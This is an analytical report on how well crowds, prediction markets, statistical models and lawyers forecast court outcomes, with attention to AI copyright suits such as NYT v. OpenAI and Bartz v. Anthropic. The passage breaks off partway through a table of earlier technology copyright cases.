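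The typical player in this crowd took part in one of the six terms, and only six people played in all of them. Participants made under 3% of the roughly 30 million predictions possible if everyone had predicted every vote. The simplest way to combine their predictions, a majority vote, got 66.4% of cases right, compared with 64.6% for always predicting reversal. That lead is about eight cases in six years, well within the margin of error.

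Katz and colleagues got much better results by ignoring most of the players. They selected players by rules such as having already predicted at least five cases or having one of the best records so far, then weighted them equally or gave more weight to those with better records. Following the single most accurate player to date got only 65.7% of cases right, because a newcomer who has been lucky once or twice can top the ranking. Considering only players who had predicted at least five cases raised accuracy to 72.8%.

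The most accurate crowd in the study also required five earlier cases. It took the 22 best-ranked players and gave each a weight of e^(−0.1 × rank), so the first counted for 0.90 and the twenty-second for 0.11. If the top six players expected a justice to affirm and the other sixteen expected a reversal, a head count would predict reversal. The weighted crowd would narrowly predict that the justice will affirm, because the top six have a combined weight of 4.29 and the others 4.16.

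To forecast each case, the researchers ranked players using only what someone could have known before that decision. If they had ranked players on all six terms and then used the leaders to forecast the cases of January 2015, they would have chosen those players partly because they got those cases right.

There are many reasonable ways to set these rules, so the team tried 277,201 of them: 99 crowd sizes, 100 minimum levels of experience and 28 combinations of the other settings, plus the simple head count. The best got 80.8% of cases and 77.1% of votes right. This is the study's headline result, but nobody in 2011 could have known which rules would produce it. Each forecast used only information available at the time, but the best rules were picked after the outcomes were known. The average crowd is a fairer guide. On cases, it beat the always-reverse rule by 9.5 points, which puts it at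 about 74%, and all but eight of the crowds beat the rule. Someone who had picked the ten best players with at least ten cases each would have landed among the good results.

Two features of the study limit how far it applies to AI litigation. It used only each player's last prediction, which most cases allowed players to make after oral argument, so the 74% figure is for forecasts made shortly before a ruling. It also left out cases that ended without a decision. *UBS v. Unión de Empleados* and *Cline v. Oklahoma Coalition for Reproductive Justice* each attracted thousands of predictions that nobody could score because the parties settled or the Court dismissed the case. Few Supreme Court cases end that way, but many lower-court lawsuits do.

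### The league since 2017

Josh Blackman, who founded the league, publishes its accuracy each summer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022* reports that the crowd correctly predicted 81% of cases in the 2021 term and 75% in the 2022 term. Its accuracy was 83% and 76% in the next two terms, a range of eight points over the four years. That range is no wider than chance would produce with fewer than 60 cases a term.

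In the 2024 term, the players predicted 76% of case outcomes correctly, only about three points better than always guessing that the Court would reverse. That is a lead of one or two cases. Their advantage was clearer on individual justices' votes, where Stiglitz puts the crowd's accuracy at about 80%, compared with 65% for the always-reverse rule. The players were far better at predicting which justices would break with the majority than at identifying the cases in which the Court would affirm.

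The winner that year was Kirill Muzyka, a Russian master's student in political science and not a lawyer. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, or 484 of 495 votes at ten points each. The 2022 winner got 83% of the available points, so Muzyka's score is better treated as an exception than as typical of careful amateurs. He relied mainly on oral argument and listened for friendly questions, because justices rarely help the side they mean to rule against. He found technical statutory cases harder to predict than famous constitutional ones, because justices often come to the technical cases without firm views. A fair use dispute would be closer to the technical cases, and forecasters have no oral argument to listen to until the case is almost over.

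### Reading a price as a probability

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is 50% expects to gain an average of 10 cents per contract by buying, while one who thinks it is 30% expects to gain by selling. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so it works as an average of traders' opinions, weighted by how much they bet.

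Theory and experience both suggest that prediction markets become more accurate as more people bet, according to a 2026 article in the magazine Asterisk, which puts trading on public markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi at billions of dollars a month. When few people trade, one person can move the price a long way, and correcting a mistake may earn too little to be worth anyone's time. A price can also be out of date, because it records the last trade, which may have happened weeks ago.

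### Ten million dollars on the tariffs

The largest test on a court case so far was *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1977 emergency powers law allowed the president to impose sweeping tariffs. Polymarket and Kalshi opened contracts on 2 September 2025 on whether the Court would rule in favour of the tariffs, and traders bet more than $10 million.

Until the end of October, the price on Polymarket implied a 40% to 50% chance that the government would win, while Kalshi's dipped into the 30s. Prices hardly moved when the two sides filed their briefs. On the morning of the oral argument, 5 November, the implied chance was about 40%. It fell to 18% while the government's lawyer, who spoke first, was still presenting his case, and afterwards settled at about 25%. Traders raised it to the mid-30s as the wait for a ruling continued into 2026, then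 lowered it again. The Court ruled against the government on 20 February.

The table gives Brier scores for several forecasts, with the result counted as 0 because the government lost.

| Forecast | Chance of a government win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 |
| How often the side that appeals usually wins | 66% | 0.44 |
| Market on the morning of the argument | 40% | 0.16 |
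| Lowest price during the argument | 18% | 0.03 |
| Market after the argument | 25% | 0.06 |
| Another exchange, 26 December 2025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Superforecasters, early February 2026 | 20% | 0.04 |

The 66% is the lower end of Feldman's estimate for petitioners, which applies because the government was asking the Court to overturn an appeals court ruling against the tariffs. *A Look at Supreme Court Tariff Decision Probabilities, Fed Chair Odds* (Torres, 2025) gives the price for 26 December. Traders did better than the historical rate even before the argument, so they had already learned something from the facts of the case. They learned more from a few minutes of questioning than from weeks of written briefs, which fits Stiglitz's finding that argument transcripts improve a model's predictions. The price may have fallen because the lawyer argued badly, or because the justices showed views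 they already held.

One case is weak evidence of whether the probabilities were right. The later price gave a 75% chance to what happened and the earlier one gave it 60%, so the ruling favours the later price by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. A trader who had given the actual outcome 99% without reading anything would have beaten everyone in the table. Testing calibration takes many contracts. DL News describes researchers who checked the prices on every political market on three exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US election. Dozens of markets on legal questions now exist, but few have been traded as heavily as the tariff one.

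Polymarket's tariff contract also came close to a dispute over its terms. Adler explains in *One Question, Two Tariffs* that the president had imposed two sets of tariffs under different orders, "reciprocal" tariffs and others that he justified by citing trafficking. Polymarket had a single contract for both. If the Court had upheld one set and struck down the other, Polymarket would have had to decide whether the government had won, and traders' money would have depended on the answer. Adler calls it luck that the Court treated both sets alike. He writes the questions for Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by its "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records, and he asked about each set separately. Before the argument, the Superforecasters thought the Court more likely to strike down the reciprocal tariffs than the others. Their February forecast of 80%, shown as 20% in the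 table, was for the reciprocal tariffs alone.

### Who will win New York Times v. OpenAI?

Forecasters have given more attention to the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft than to any other AI case. On Metaculus, they chose among five outcomes. Manifold's *New York Times vs. OpenAI* (2023) offered four and counted only the original lawsuit, not appeals. Manifold's *Will the New York Times (NYT) achieve a favorable outcome* used a looser test that counts a settlement with money or other concessions for the newspaper as a win. Kalshi's *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?* is the only one of these questions traded with real money. It pays out if the trial court in New York finds OpenAI liable on any of the newspaper's claims. ClearMarket's *Will The New York Times win its lawsuit against OpenAI?* (2026) recorded a later price for the Kalshi contract.

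| Forecast | Date | Size | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: settlement / defendants win / Times wins | Undated | 32 forecasters | 51% / 27% / 15% |
| Manifold: settlement / OpenAI wins / Times wins | Undated | 406 traders, 39,000 in play money | 32% / 20% / 25% |
| Manifold: "favourable outcome" for the Times | Undated | 76 traders, 9,112 in play money | 78% |
| Kalshi: OpenAI liable on any claim | Undated, March 2025 or later | $29,186 traded in total | 34% |
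| ClearMarket: the same Kalshi contract | 3 June 2026 | $30,431 in total, $13 in the last day | 57% |

Forecasts of the chance that the Times "wins" range from 15% to 78%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions' rules. Counting settlements as well as outright wins raises the Metaculus forecast from 15% to about 66% and the larger Manifold market's from 25% to 57%. Both are still below 78%, so the rest of the gap must come from the dates, the forecasters or other differences in the rules. Two more Manifold markets differed mainly in their deadline. Traders put the chance of the Times winning a lawsuit at all at 50%, and the chance of a win before the end of 2025 at 29%.

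Kalshi's rise from 34% to 57% is weak evidence of news about the case, because only about $1,250 changed hands between the two prices and the whole market traded just $13 on the day of the second. ClearMarket, which grades contracts on the clarity of their rules, gave this one a C because Kalshi had not committed to a source for the result. The price is also hard to reconcile with the others. The contract pays out only if the case doesn't settle before the ruling, the judge rules before 2028 and the Times wins at least one claim. If the chance of an early settlement is 35%, the other two conditions would need a combined 88% chance to justify a price of 57 cents. If there were also a 20% chance that the ruling came too late, even a certain win would justify only 52 cents.

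The contract would pay out if the newspaper won on any of its claims. It would do so even if the judge held that training was fair use but found OpenAI liable for articles that ChatGPT reproduced. The 57% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that courts will forbid unlicensed training.

The 35% chance of a settlement with the Times is ChatGPT's estimate, which the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) requested in September 2025. The chatbot also gave a 55% chance of settlement in the authors' class actions against OpenAI and Microsoft. These estimates have no deadline, and nobody can score them until the cases end. Seven months earlier, the blog's *What are the odds the Supreme Court finds AI training is fair* compared guesses made after the first ruling against an AI developer. The investor Jason Calacanis gave OpenAI a 5% or 10% chance of losing to the Times, the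 blog's estimate of the odds against fair use was at least 50%, and ChatGPT's estimate of the chance that the Supreme Court would find fair use was 60%. These opinions concern different courts, and Calacanis's concerns only one defendant.

The Metaculus question passed its deadline, 1 January 2026, with the case still pending. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the parties filed for summary judgment only in September 2026. If Metaculus counts a case still pending at the deadline as "Other", which forecasters had given 5%, the forecast was badly wrong, although it may still turn out to be right about who wins. The number of forecasters later reached 68, but more people could not make up for a deadline that came too early. Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025), a similar question about the image generator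 Midjourney, has a deadline at the end of 2028, which gives the court time to rule. However, only five people had made a forecast, and they gave a settlement the highest probability, 33%.

### Did Anthropic's payment count?

The clearest surprise in AI litigation so far was Anthropic's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Several groups had estimated the odds of something close to it, and most put them low. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) was about whether the parties would settle the piracy claims before the date set for trial. The question opened on 1 August 2025 and closed "Yes" on 26 August, when the crowd forecast was 25%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.56, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Only 11 people had made 19 forecasts, while older questions on the site averaged 155 people and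 461 forecasts. The forecasters had less than a month to make predictions, and the settlement talks were private.

On Manifold, the same settlement counted against traders who had bet "Yes" because they correctly expected a payment of more than $1 billion. The market *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages* had stood at 22%, with 55 traders and 12,000 in play money. Under its rules, only a court order counted, and a settlement would resolve the question "No". When the deal became public, a trader asked whether this applied even to a settlement of over $1 billion. The market's creator confirmed that it did, and the price fell to 3%.

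On 10 June 2023, Metaculus opened its question about a payment of at least $100 million before 2026. The median community forecast, from 60 people, was 10%, and the middle half of their answers lay between 6% and 15%. The mean was 15.3% because a minority gave much higher odds. A later page, from after mid-July 2025, showed a forecast of 4%. The 15.5% forecast of 30 October 2025 came from a separate copy of the question that included automated forecasters.

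Whether these forecasts were good depends on whether the settlement counts as an "order" to pay. Judge William Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in the autumn of 2025, and AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists a first instalment of $300 million due by 2 October 2025. A loose reading would count his approval as an order, made three months before the question's deadline and for three times the required amount. A strict reading would not, because Anthropic had agreed to the payment. Final approval did not come until July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026).

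The strict reading is more natural, and under it the question resolves "No". The 10% forecast then scores 0.01 and the 4% forecast 0.002, both excellent. On the loose reading they score 0.81 and 0.92, close to the worst possible. A drop to 4% after the deal would make sense for people who expected the strict reading, and it would not show what they thought of Anthropic's legal position. An insurer estimating the chance of a nine-figure payment over training data would have found both forecasts far too low, however Metaculus resolved the question.

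### When will a case end?

Some questions were only about timing. Manifold's *Which of these outcomes of the NYT vs. OpenAI lawsuit will occur?* let traders bet on whether the Times case would be "fully resolved somehow, including all appeals" by the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. An early copy of the page showed prices of 34%, 68% and 81%, and a later copy showed 1.9%, 5% and 35%. Neither copy is dated, but between them the number of traders grew only from 210 to 211, and the play money traded from about 23,000 to 27,000.

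The first two deadlines passed with the case unresolved. The third is less than four weeks away, and only a sudden settlement could meet it, because summary judgment was just recently argued on paper and any appeal is still to come. Early traders had put the chance of a full resolution by the end of 2025 at 68%. That was about two years after the newspaper filed its complaint on 27 December 2023, and a trial, an appeal and a Supreme Court petition would take longer at the pace of most large federal cases. The traders may have expected a settlement, but they put the chance of one before a verdict at only 44%.

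That page also shows how prices behave when few people trade. Of its 19 outcomes, 13 had the same price in both copies. Traders gave a 53% chance to a settlement of more than $10 million before a verdict, but only a 44% chance to any settlement before a verdict. The second chance should be at least as high as the first, because a settlement of more than $10 million counts as a settlement of any size. In a busy market, someone would have bought the cheaper contract and sold the more expensive one until the contradiction disappeared.

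Other timing forecasts were also too early. Manifold's *Will the legality of AI training on copyrighted works be settled* gave a 25% chance that the law would be settled in favour of copyright owners before 2026, based on 21 traders and 843 in play money. No appeals court had ruled by then. In March, PredictMarketCap relayed a 26% chance from Kalshi that the Supreme Court would take an AI copyright case before 2027. Little time is left for that, since the most likely candidate, the Westlaw case, was still before the Third Circuit in November. Manifold has listed a 59% chance that the justices will rule on the copyright status of AI outputs before 2028, but a suitable case would have to reach them very soon.

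The blog that asked ChatGPT for settlement odds also forecasts rulings from judges' calendars. In September 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) named Judge F. Dennis Saylor, who is hearing the record labels' suit against the music generator Suno, as the most likely to issue the next fair use ruling on AI. It had revised its forecast after judges changed the schedules in two other suits, and it now expected no such ruling before 2026. It also warned that if Suno settled, another judge would rule next. A calendar gives the earliest date a ruling could come, and courts often rule later.

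### Outcome forecasts against timing forecasts

Seven forecasts on AI cases have passed their deadlines or closed with a reasonably clear result. The table uses the early prices for the Manifold question on the end of the Times case.

| Event | Forecaster | Chance | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction for the Times by 1 March 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 7% | No | 0.005 |
| The same by 1 January 2026 | Good Judgment Open | 20% | No | 0.04 |
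| Anthropic settles piracy claims by 1 December 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Times case fully over by the end of 2024 | Manifold | 34% | No | 0.12 |
| The same by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 68% | No | 0.46 |
| Times wins a case by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 29% | No | 0.08 |
| Training law settled for copyright owners before 2026 | Manifold | 25% | No | 0.06 |

The crowds' average is 0.19, somewhat better than a coin toss, but a person who answered 10% to every question would have done better, with an average of 0.12. Using Manifold's later prices instead of its early ones improves the crowds' average to 0.11, but much of the time had run out by then, which makes such a forecast easier. Seven questions, five of them about one lawsuit, are far too few to rank the sites. Among the forecasts whose crowd size is known, the 7% on Good Judgment Open had the most participation,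 with 53 people making 138 forecasts between July 2024 and March 2025, but that was only about a third of the site's usual turnout.

All seven had deadlines, and none is a clean test of whether crowds can predict who wins an AI case, because nobody has yet scored such a test. Outcome forecasts have a better record at the Supreme Court, but they are also easier to test there. The Court nearly always decides a case by early summer of the term in which it hears the case, so FantasySCOTUS players don't have to predict when it will rule, and the league drops the few cases that end without a ruling. In a trial court, the parties can settle on any day and a judge can take a year to rule on a motion, so a question about who wins before a given date becomes mostly a question about the date.

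The crowds erred on timing in both directions. Early Manifold traders expected the Times case to end too soon, and Good Judgment Open forecasters thought Anthropic was unlikely to settle as soon as it did. A ruling must follow earlier procedural steps, so people who know the procedure can rule out early dates. A settlement needs only the parties' agreement, and it becomes more attractive as a trial approaches. Forecasters who estimate rulings and settlements separately, then combine the estimates, would avoid the contradictions in the Manifold and Kalshi prices.

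The summary judgment motions in the Times case should give the first proper test of an outcome forecast. Kalshi's contract will pay out if the judge finds OpenAI liable on any claim before 2028, regardless of whether or how the ruling addresses training.

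## How predictable are ordinary lawsuits?

Most of the forecasting record comes from the Supreme Court, but ordinary lawsuits usually end in the trial court where they start, often in a settlement. Forecasters therefore have to allow for a settlement as well as a win or loss for the plaintiff. Nearly all the AI cases are still in trial courts.

### A forecast at every filing

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) measured how well a computer model could forecast the outcomes of pending civil cases. They took a random sample of 102,721 cases, containing 835,190 filings and court orders, from the state and federal courts of 12 states, including California, New York and Delaware. The cases were filed between 1996 and 2022. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases and won 22%, and the court record showed a settlement in the other 34%.

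The model made a new forecast with each new document. A language model first answered a fixed list of questions about the document, such as the area of law, the types of parties, the money at stake and whether the judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. Other software converted the text into numbers to find the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar earlier cases, and recorded how often plaintiffs had won them. The team added the track records of the judge and the law firms in similar cases. A series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, then turned these 98 inputs into a probability for each ending.

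Lera and colleagues avoided the flaw in studies that "predicted" judgments from the court's own account of the facts. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything that reached the court on or after the same date. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, or 20,545 cases and about 143,000 documents.

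The model predicted the correct ending for 61% of the test documents, while always guessing settlement would have been correct for 45%. These percentages count documents, so a case with thirty filings affects them thirty times as much as a case with one. When the team trained the model on data from some states and tested it on data from others, accuracy fell to 54%.

The model was much more accurate when it was confident. When it assigned a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time for plaintiff wins and 95% of the time for plaintiff losses, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty. Forecasts in the middle of the probability range were right about half the time. The model was also much more likely to predict a settlement than a plaintiff win. It correctly identified 84% of the documents from settled cases but only 40% of those from cases that plaintiffs won,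 and 43% of its settlement forecasts were wrong.

The five most useful inputs all measured how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases. Information about judges and law firms added little, although Zambrano's study of French judges suggests otherwise. Lera and colleagues caution that a judge's influence may already show up in the results of similar cases. This method is harder to apply to an AI training case because courts have finished very few similar lawsuits.

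### Putting a number on uncertainty

Lera and colleagues wanted to know which cases are hard to predict, so they needed to measure how unsure each forecast was. They used entropy, which is zero when a forecast gives one ending 100% and highest when it gives every ending the same chance. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p: multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. For a forecast of 70% for a settlement, 20% for a plaintiff loss and 10% for a plaintiff win:

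0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.25, 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.32 and 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.23, so H = 0.80.

| Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff loses | Settlement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.80 |
| 22% | 44% | 34% | 1.06 |
| 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 1.10 |

The fifth row is the forecast based only on how often each ending occurred in the whole sample. The model's average entropy was a little over 0.8, so its forecast for a typical document was about as uncertain as the 70/20/10 forecast. Entropy measures only how spread out a forecast is. A forecast can be very confident and wrong, which is why the 95% and 97% figures matter.

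### Where the AI cases fall

Intellectual property suits were among the hardest to predict, along with property disputes and business and corporate cases. Injury claims and other torts were the easiest. The gap between intellectual property and tort cases was large, about one standard deviation of entropy. Cases were also harder to predict in federal court and when either party was a company.

The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft has all of these features. The study's estimates add up to an average entropy about 1.5 standard deviations higher for a copyright suit between two companies in federal court than for one person's injury claim against a company in state court. The features that Lera and colleagues tested, including how similar cases ended, explained 35% of the variation in entropy, so some copyright suits between companies will be easy to predict.

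Many cases over AI outputs, such as false statements or harmful advice, are torts. They may be less predictable than torts in general, whose predictability probably comes largely from routine claims with thousands of close precedents. Older work by Joel Waldfogel is also evidence against the ranking. He inferred uncertainty from trial rates and win rates and found torts less certain than contract and property cases, although his estimates were for cases that reached trial.

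Extra information about a case helped least in the most uncertain cases, where a forecaster would most want it. The team compared the full model with a simpler one that used only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of parties. The simpler model was right 58% of the time, three points less than the full one. In the clearest cases the two rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the most uncertain cases they disagreed on 45% of documents and were right about equally often. A language model that weighed the legal arguments might do better, but the study did not test one.

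Hard cases also lasted longer. Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, but among cases of the same final length it stayed between 0.82 and 0.84. The overall average rose because the easy cases ended sooner, leaving the hard ones.

This result suggests that forecasters gain little by waiting for more filings. Within cases of a given length, the forecasts did not become more confident as filings accumulated, even though the model received every new document, including rulings on motions. Traders' prices in the tariff case barely reacted to the briefs either. A single ruling can still transform a case, and a summary judgment decision in the Times case might well do so. But if that case is hard to predict now, another year of briefs probably won't make it easy.

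### Why uncertain disputes stay in court

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) used a simple account of bargaining to predict that courts will mostly see hard cases, because the parties settle the easy ones.

Suppose a publisher sues an AI company for $10 million. A trial would cost each side $1 million, and negotiating costs nothing. The publisher thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, so it expects to net $4.5 million from a trial (55% of $10 million, minus $1 million in costs). The company puts the publisher's chance at 45%, so it expects a trial to cost it $5.5 million (45% of $10 million, plus $1 million in costs). Any payment between those two figures leaves both sides better off than they expect to be after a trial, so they settle.

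Now suppose each side is more confident. The publisher puts its chance at 65% and the company puts it at 35%. The publisher wants at least $5.5 million, the company will pay at most $4.5 million, and they go to trial. In general, the parties fail to settle when

P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) ÷ J,

where P₁ and P₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling and J is the sum at stake. Here the right-hand side is 20 percentage points. The first pair of estimates differed by 10 points and the second by 30.

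Two sides studying the same facts are most likely to disagree enough to go to trial when the case is close. Priest and Klein imagined every dispute as a point on a line, set by how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Each side estimates that point with some error. Klerman and Lee work through the arithmetic in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. A plaintiff whose estimate falls exactly on the legal standard gives itself a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence gives the plaintiff a 16% chance, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is already two standard deviations on the defendant's side, the same disagreement gives chances of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. With the publisher's costs, the close case goes to trial and the lopsided one settles.

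Priest and Klein are best known for concluding that plaintiffs should win about half of the cases that go to trial, provided the two sides have the same amount at stake. In AI cases the stakes are often unequal. If losing to the publisher would encourage other claims and cost the company $30 million in all, the company would pay up to $11.5 million to avoid a trial, even though it still puts the publisher's chance of winning at 35%, so the case would settle instead of going to trial. Defendants with more at stake tend to settle the cases they might lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so plaintiffs win fewer than half of the trials. A publisher that wants to protect its whole licensing business also has extra stakes, which raises the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

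An AI company knows what it copied long before the plaintiff does. Klerman and Lee describe later models in which one side knows more about the facts than the other. In these models, defendants who are likely to lose accept settlement offers, so those left in court have stronger cases. The AI disputes that end in a ruling may therefore be a poor guide to the ones that settled.

### Testing the argument

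Researchers can seldom find out how a settled case would have ended. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, found an exception in medieval England, where judges for a time asked juries for verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. In a modern study that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review medical malpractice files. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% ended in a trial, compared with 23% of those that did not.

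In a set of New York City cases, however, settlements on average nearly equaled trial awards multiplied by the chance of winning, which suggests that tried cases differed little, if at all, from settled ones. Klerman and Lee conclude that the two groups do generally differ, but that the evidence for a 50% win rate is weak. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99% of cases settle, since only about 1% go to trial. But judges decide many cases on motions, and a better estimate of the American settlement rate is about two-thirds.

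Stiglitz tested Priest and Klein's theory with forecasts instead of win rates. A 50% win rate can come from cases that were all toss-ups, which fits the theory, or from a mix of certain winners and certain losers, which doesn't. For the 2024 term, his model's average predicted chance of reversal was 65%. Most cases were not far from the middle, and very few looked like sure losers for either side. He considers this largely consistent with the theory, given the Court's usual lean towards reversal. The average was lowest, at 54%, in criminal procedure, where a defendant facing prison has reason to pursue a weak appeal.

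Even with a calibrated model, this test can make cases look less predictable than they are. A calibrated model that couldn't tell strong cases from weak ones would put every forecast near the middle, even if the lawyers knew who would win. Stiglitz's model does better than that, but some of the uncertainty in its forecasts must come from the model's limitations rather than from the cases. Lera and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their entropy scores, which can't separate unsettled law from facts missing from the record.

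### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Bargaining depends on what the parties believe, and they get much of that from their lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tested lawyers' predictions on real cases. Lawyers from 44 states each chose a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months, named the minimum result they would count as a win, and gave the probability of getting that result or better. The researchers telephoned them after the case ended. In all, 481 lawyers completed both interviews, and 70% of their cases were civil.

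The lawyers' average confidence was 64%, and 57% of them achieved their goal. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and civil defendants were both 65% confident on average, but 52% of the plaintiffs' lawyers succeeded, compared with 63% of the defendants' lawyers. Estimates between 46% and 65% were fairly accurate, while lawyers who gave lower estimates did better than they expected. The most confident lawyers were the most overconfident, and those who estimated a chance of 86% to 100% succeeded 70% of the time, according to the UCI News article *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

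Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as confident as the others and succeeded about as often. Asking lawyers for reasons they might fail, before asking for a probability, did not help either. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without the exercise, and 18 lawyers declined to give even one reason.

One explanation for lawyers' overconfidence is that some later believe they met goals they had missed. After their cases ended, 66% said they had met their goal, but only 57% had met the goal they first wrote down. Two-thirds of those who fell short were pleased with the result. Lawyers may also choose clients whose cases they already believe in, but that can't be the whole explanation, because students assigned a side at random in laboratory experiments also overestimated its strength. This led some of them to miss a deal.

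If two typical civil lawyers had exactly opposite goals, the plaintiff's lawyer would put the plaintiff's chance at 65% and the defendant's lawyer would put it at 35%. The publisher and the AI company went to trial because of those same estimates. Real goals are often less opposed, since a modest settlement can satisfy both sides, and 59% of the cases in the study settled. The study also covered few disputes like the AI ones, as copyright was part of a miscellaneous group that made up 8% of the civil cases. Still, a confident statement from either side's lawyer in an AI case is poor evidence about who will win.

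The study also shows how unreliable trial dates are. Of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, 331 (39%) dropped out of the analysis because the court had postponed the trial beyond the end of the study. These lawyers had chosen a case they expected to reach trial within a year.

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared rejected settlement offers with the final award or verdict in 2,054 cases. According to a summary by Trueman, writing for an organisation of mediators, plaintiffs did worse than the offer almost 60% of the time, at an average cost of about $40,000. Defendants did worse only about 25% of the time, but at an average cost of about $1.1 million. Averaged over all the cases, these costs come to about $24,000 per plaintiff and $275,000 per defendant.

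A bad result doesn't prove that rejecting the offer was a mistake. A plaintiff who turns down $1 million for a 40% chance of $5 million will usually end up with less, but the gamble is worth $2 million on average before costs. The pattern among defendants is harder to excuse this way, because a defendant that wins three times in four can still lose a great deal overall.

### Settlement as an outcome

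A forecast of who will win a lawsuit should also include the chance that it settles. In Lera and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled. That share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the cases that were hardest to predict.

The fall in settlement among the most uncertain cases fits Priest and Klein's theory, since the two sides may be too far apart to agree. The theory doesn't explain the low settlement rate among clear cases, because parties who expect the same result should settle readily. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these clear cases were never really contested. A defendant with no defence may not turn up, and a judge may throw out a hopeless claim. Neither is likely when a large publisher sues a large AI company. The way uncertainty is measured also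 produces part of the pattern, because the most uncertain forecast possible puts the probability of settlement at exactly one-third.

The settlement odds for the Times case, 53% on Metaculus and 32% on Manifold, are close to the study's rates for cases of medium and high uncertainty, so neither looks unreasonable. The true settlement rates are probably higher, because the study counted only settlements identified in the court record. Parties often settle privately and the plaintiff then drops the suit, which the study coded as a plaintiff loss. If OpenAI privately paid the Times a large sum and the newspaper dropped its suit, this method could record a defeat for the Times. A class settlement such as Anthropic's needs a judge's approval, so it would be recorded correctly.

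The model also had no access to the negotiations, just as Good Judgment Open's forecasters had none before Anthropic's settlement. Lera and colleagues regard the accuracy of their forecasts as a lower bound because more information of this kind could only improve them.

However, the choice of cases may have made the model look more accurate than it is. The sample stops with suits filed in 2022, before most of the AI cases began, and leaves out any case without a recorded final result, such as the unfinished Westlaw suit. Since hard cases last longer, the missing ones were probably harder than average, especially among the most recent filings that the team used for testing.

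The study's three outcome categories also don't record why a case ended as it did. A ruling that training is fair use and a dismissal because an author never registered her copyright would both count as plaintiff losses. Forecasting a fair use ruling therefore requires multiplying the forecast of who wins by the chance that the judge reaches that question.

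## How long did courts take to settle earlier disputes over new technology?

Lera and colleagues found that hard cases last longer, but their sample covers every kind of civil dispute. A narrower reference class is lawsuits in which copyright owners challenged a new way of copying or sharing their work. Ten well-known American examples, filed between 1976 and 2018, varied widely in length. One reached a final answer in 14 months, two took more than ten years, and another settled after seven years without a final answer.

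### Ten lawsuits and their dates

The table counts time from the date the plaintiffs filed their complaint. The "final word" is the last ruling on the main legal question: a Supreme Court decision, the Court's refusal to hear the case or, if the question went no higher, the appeals court's last opinion on it. The lawsuit could continue after that, over damages or the wording of an injunction.

| Case | Filed | First merits ruling | First appeals ruling | Final word | Years to appeals ruling | Years to final word |
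|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony v. Universal (video recorders) | Nov 1976 | Oct 1979 | Oct 1981 | Jan 1984 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Kelly v. Arriba (image search) | Apr 1999 | Dec 1999 | Feb 2002 | Jul 2003 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| A&M Records v. Napster (file sharing) | Dec 1999 | Jul 2000 | Feb 2001 | Feb 2001 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MGM v. Grokster (file sharing) | Oct 2001 | Apr 2003 | Aug 2004 | Jun 2005 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
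| Perfect 10 v. Amazon (image search) | Nov 2004 | Feb 2006 | May 2007 | Dec 2007 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Authors Guild v. Google (book scanning) | Sep 2005 | Nov 2013 | Oct 2015 | Apr 2016 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
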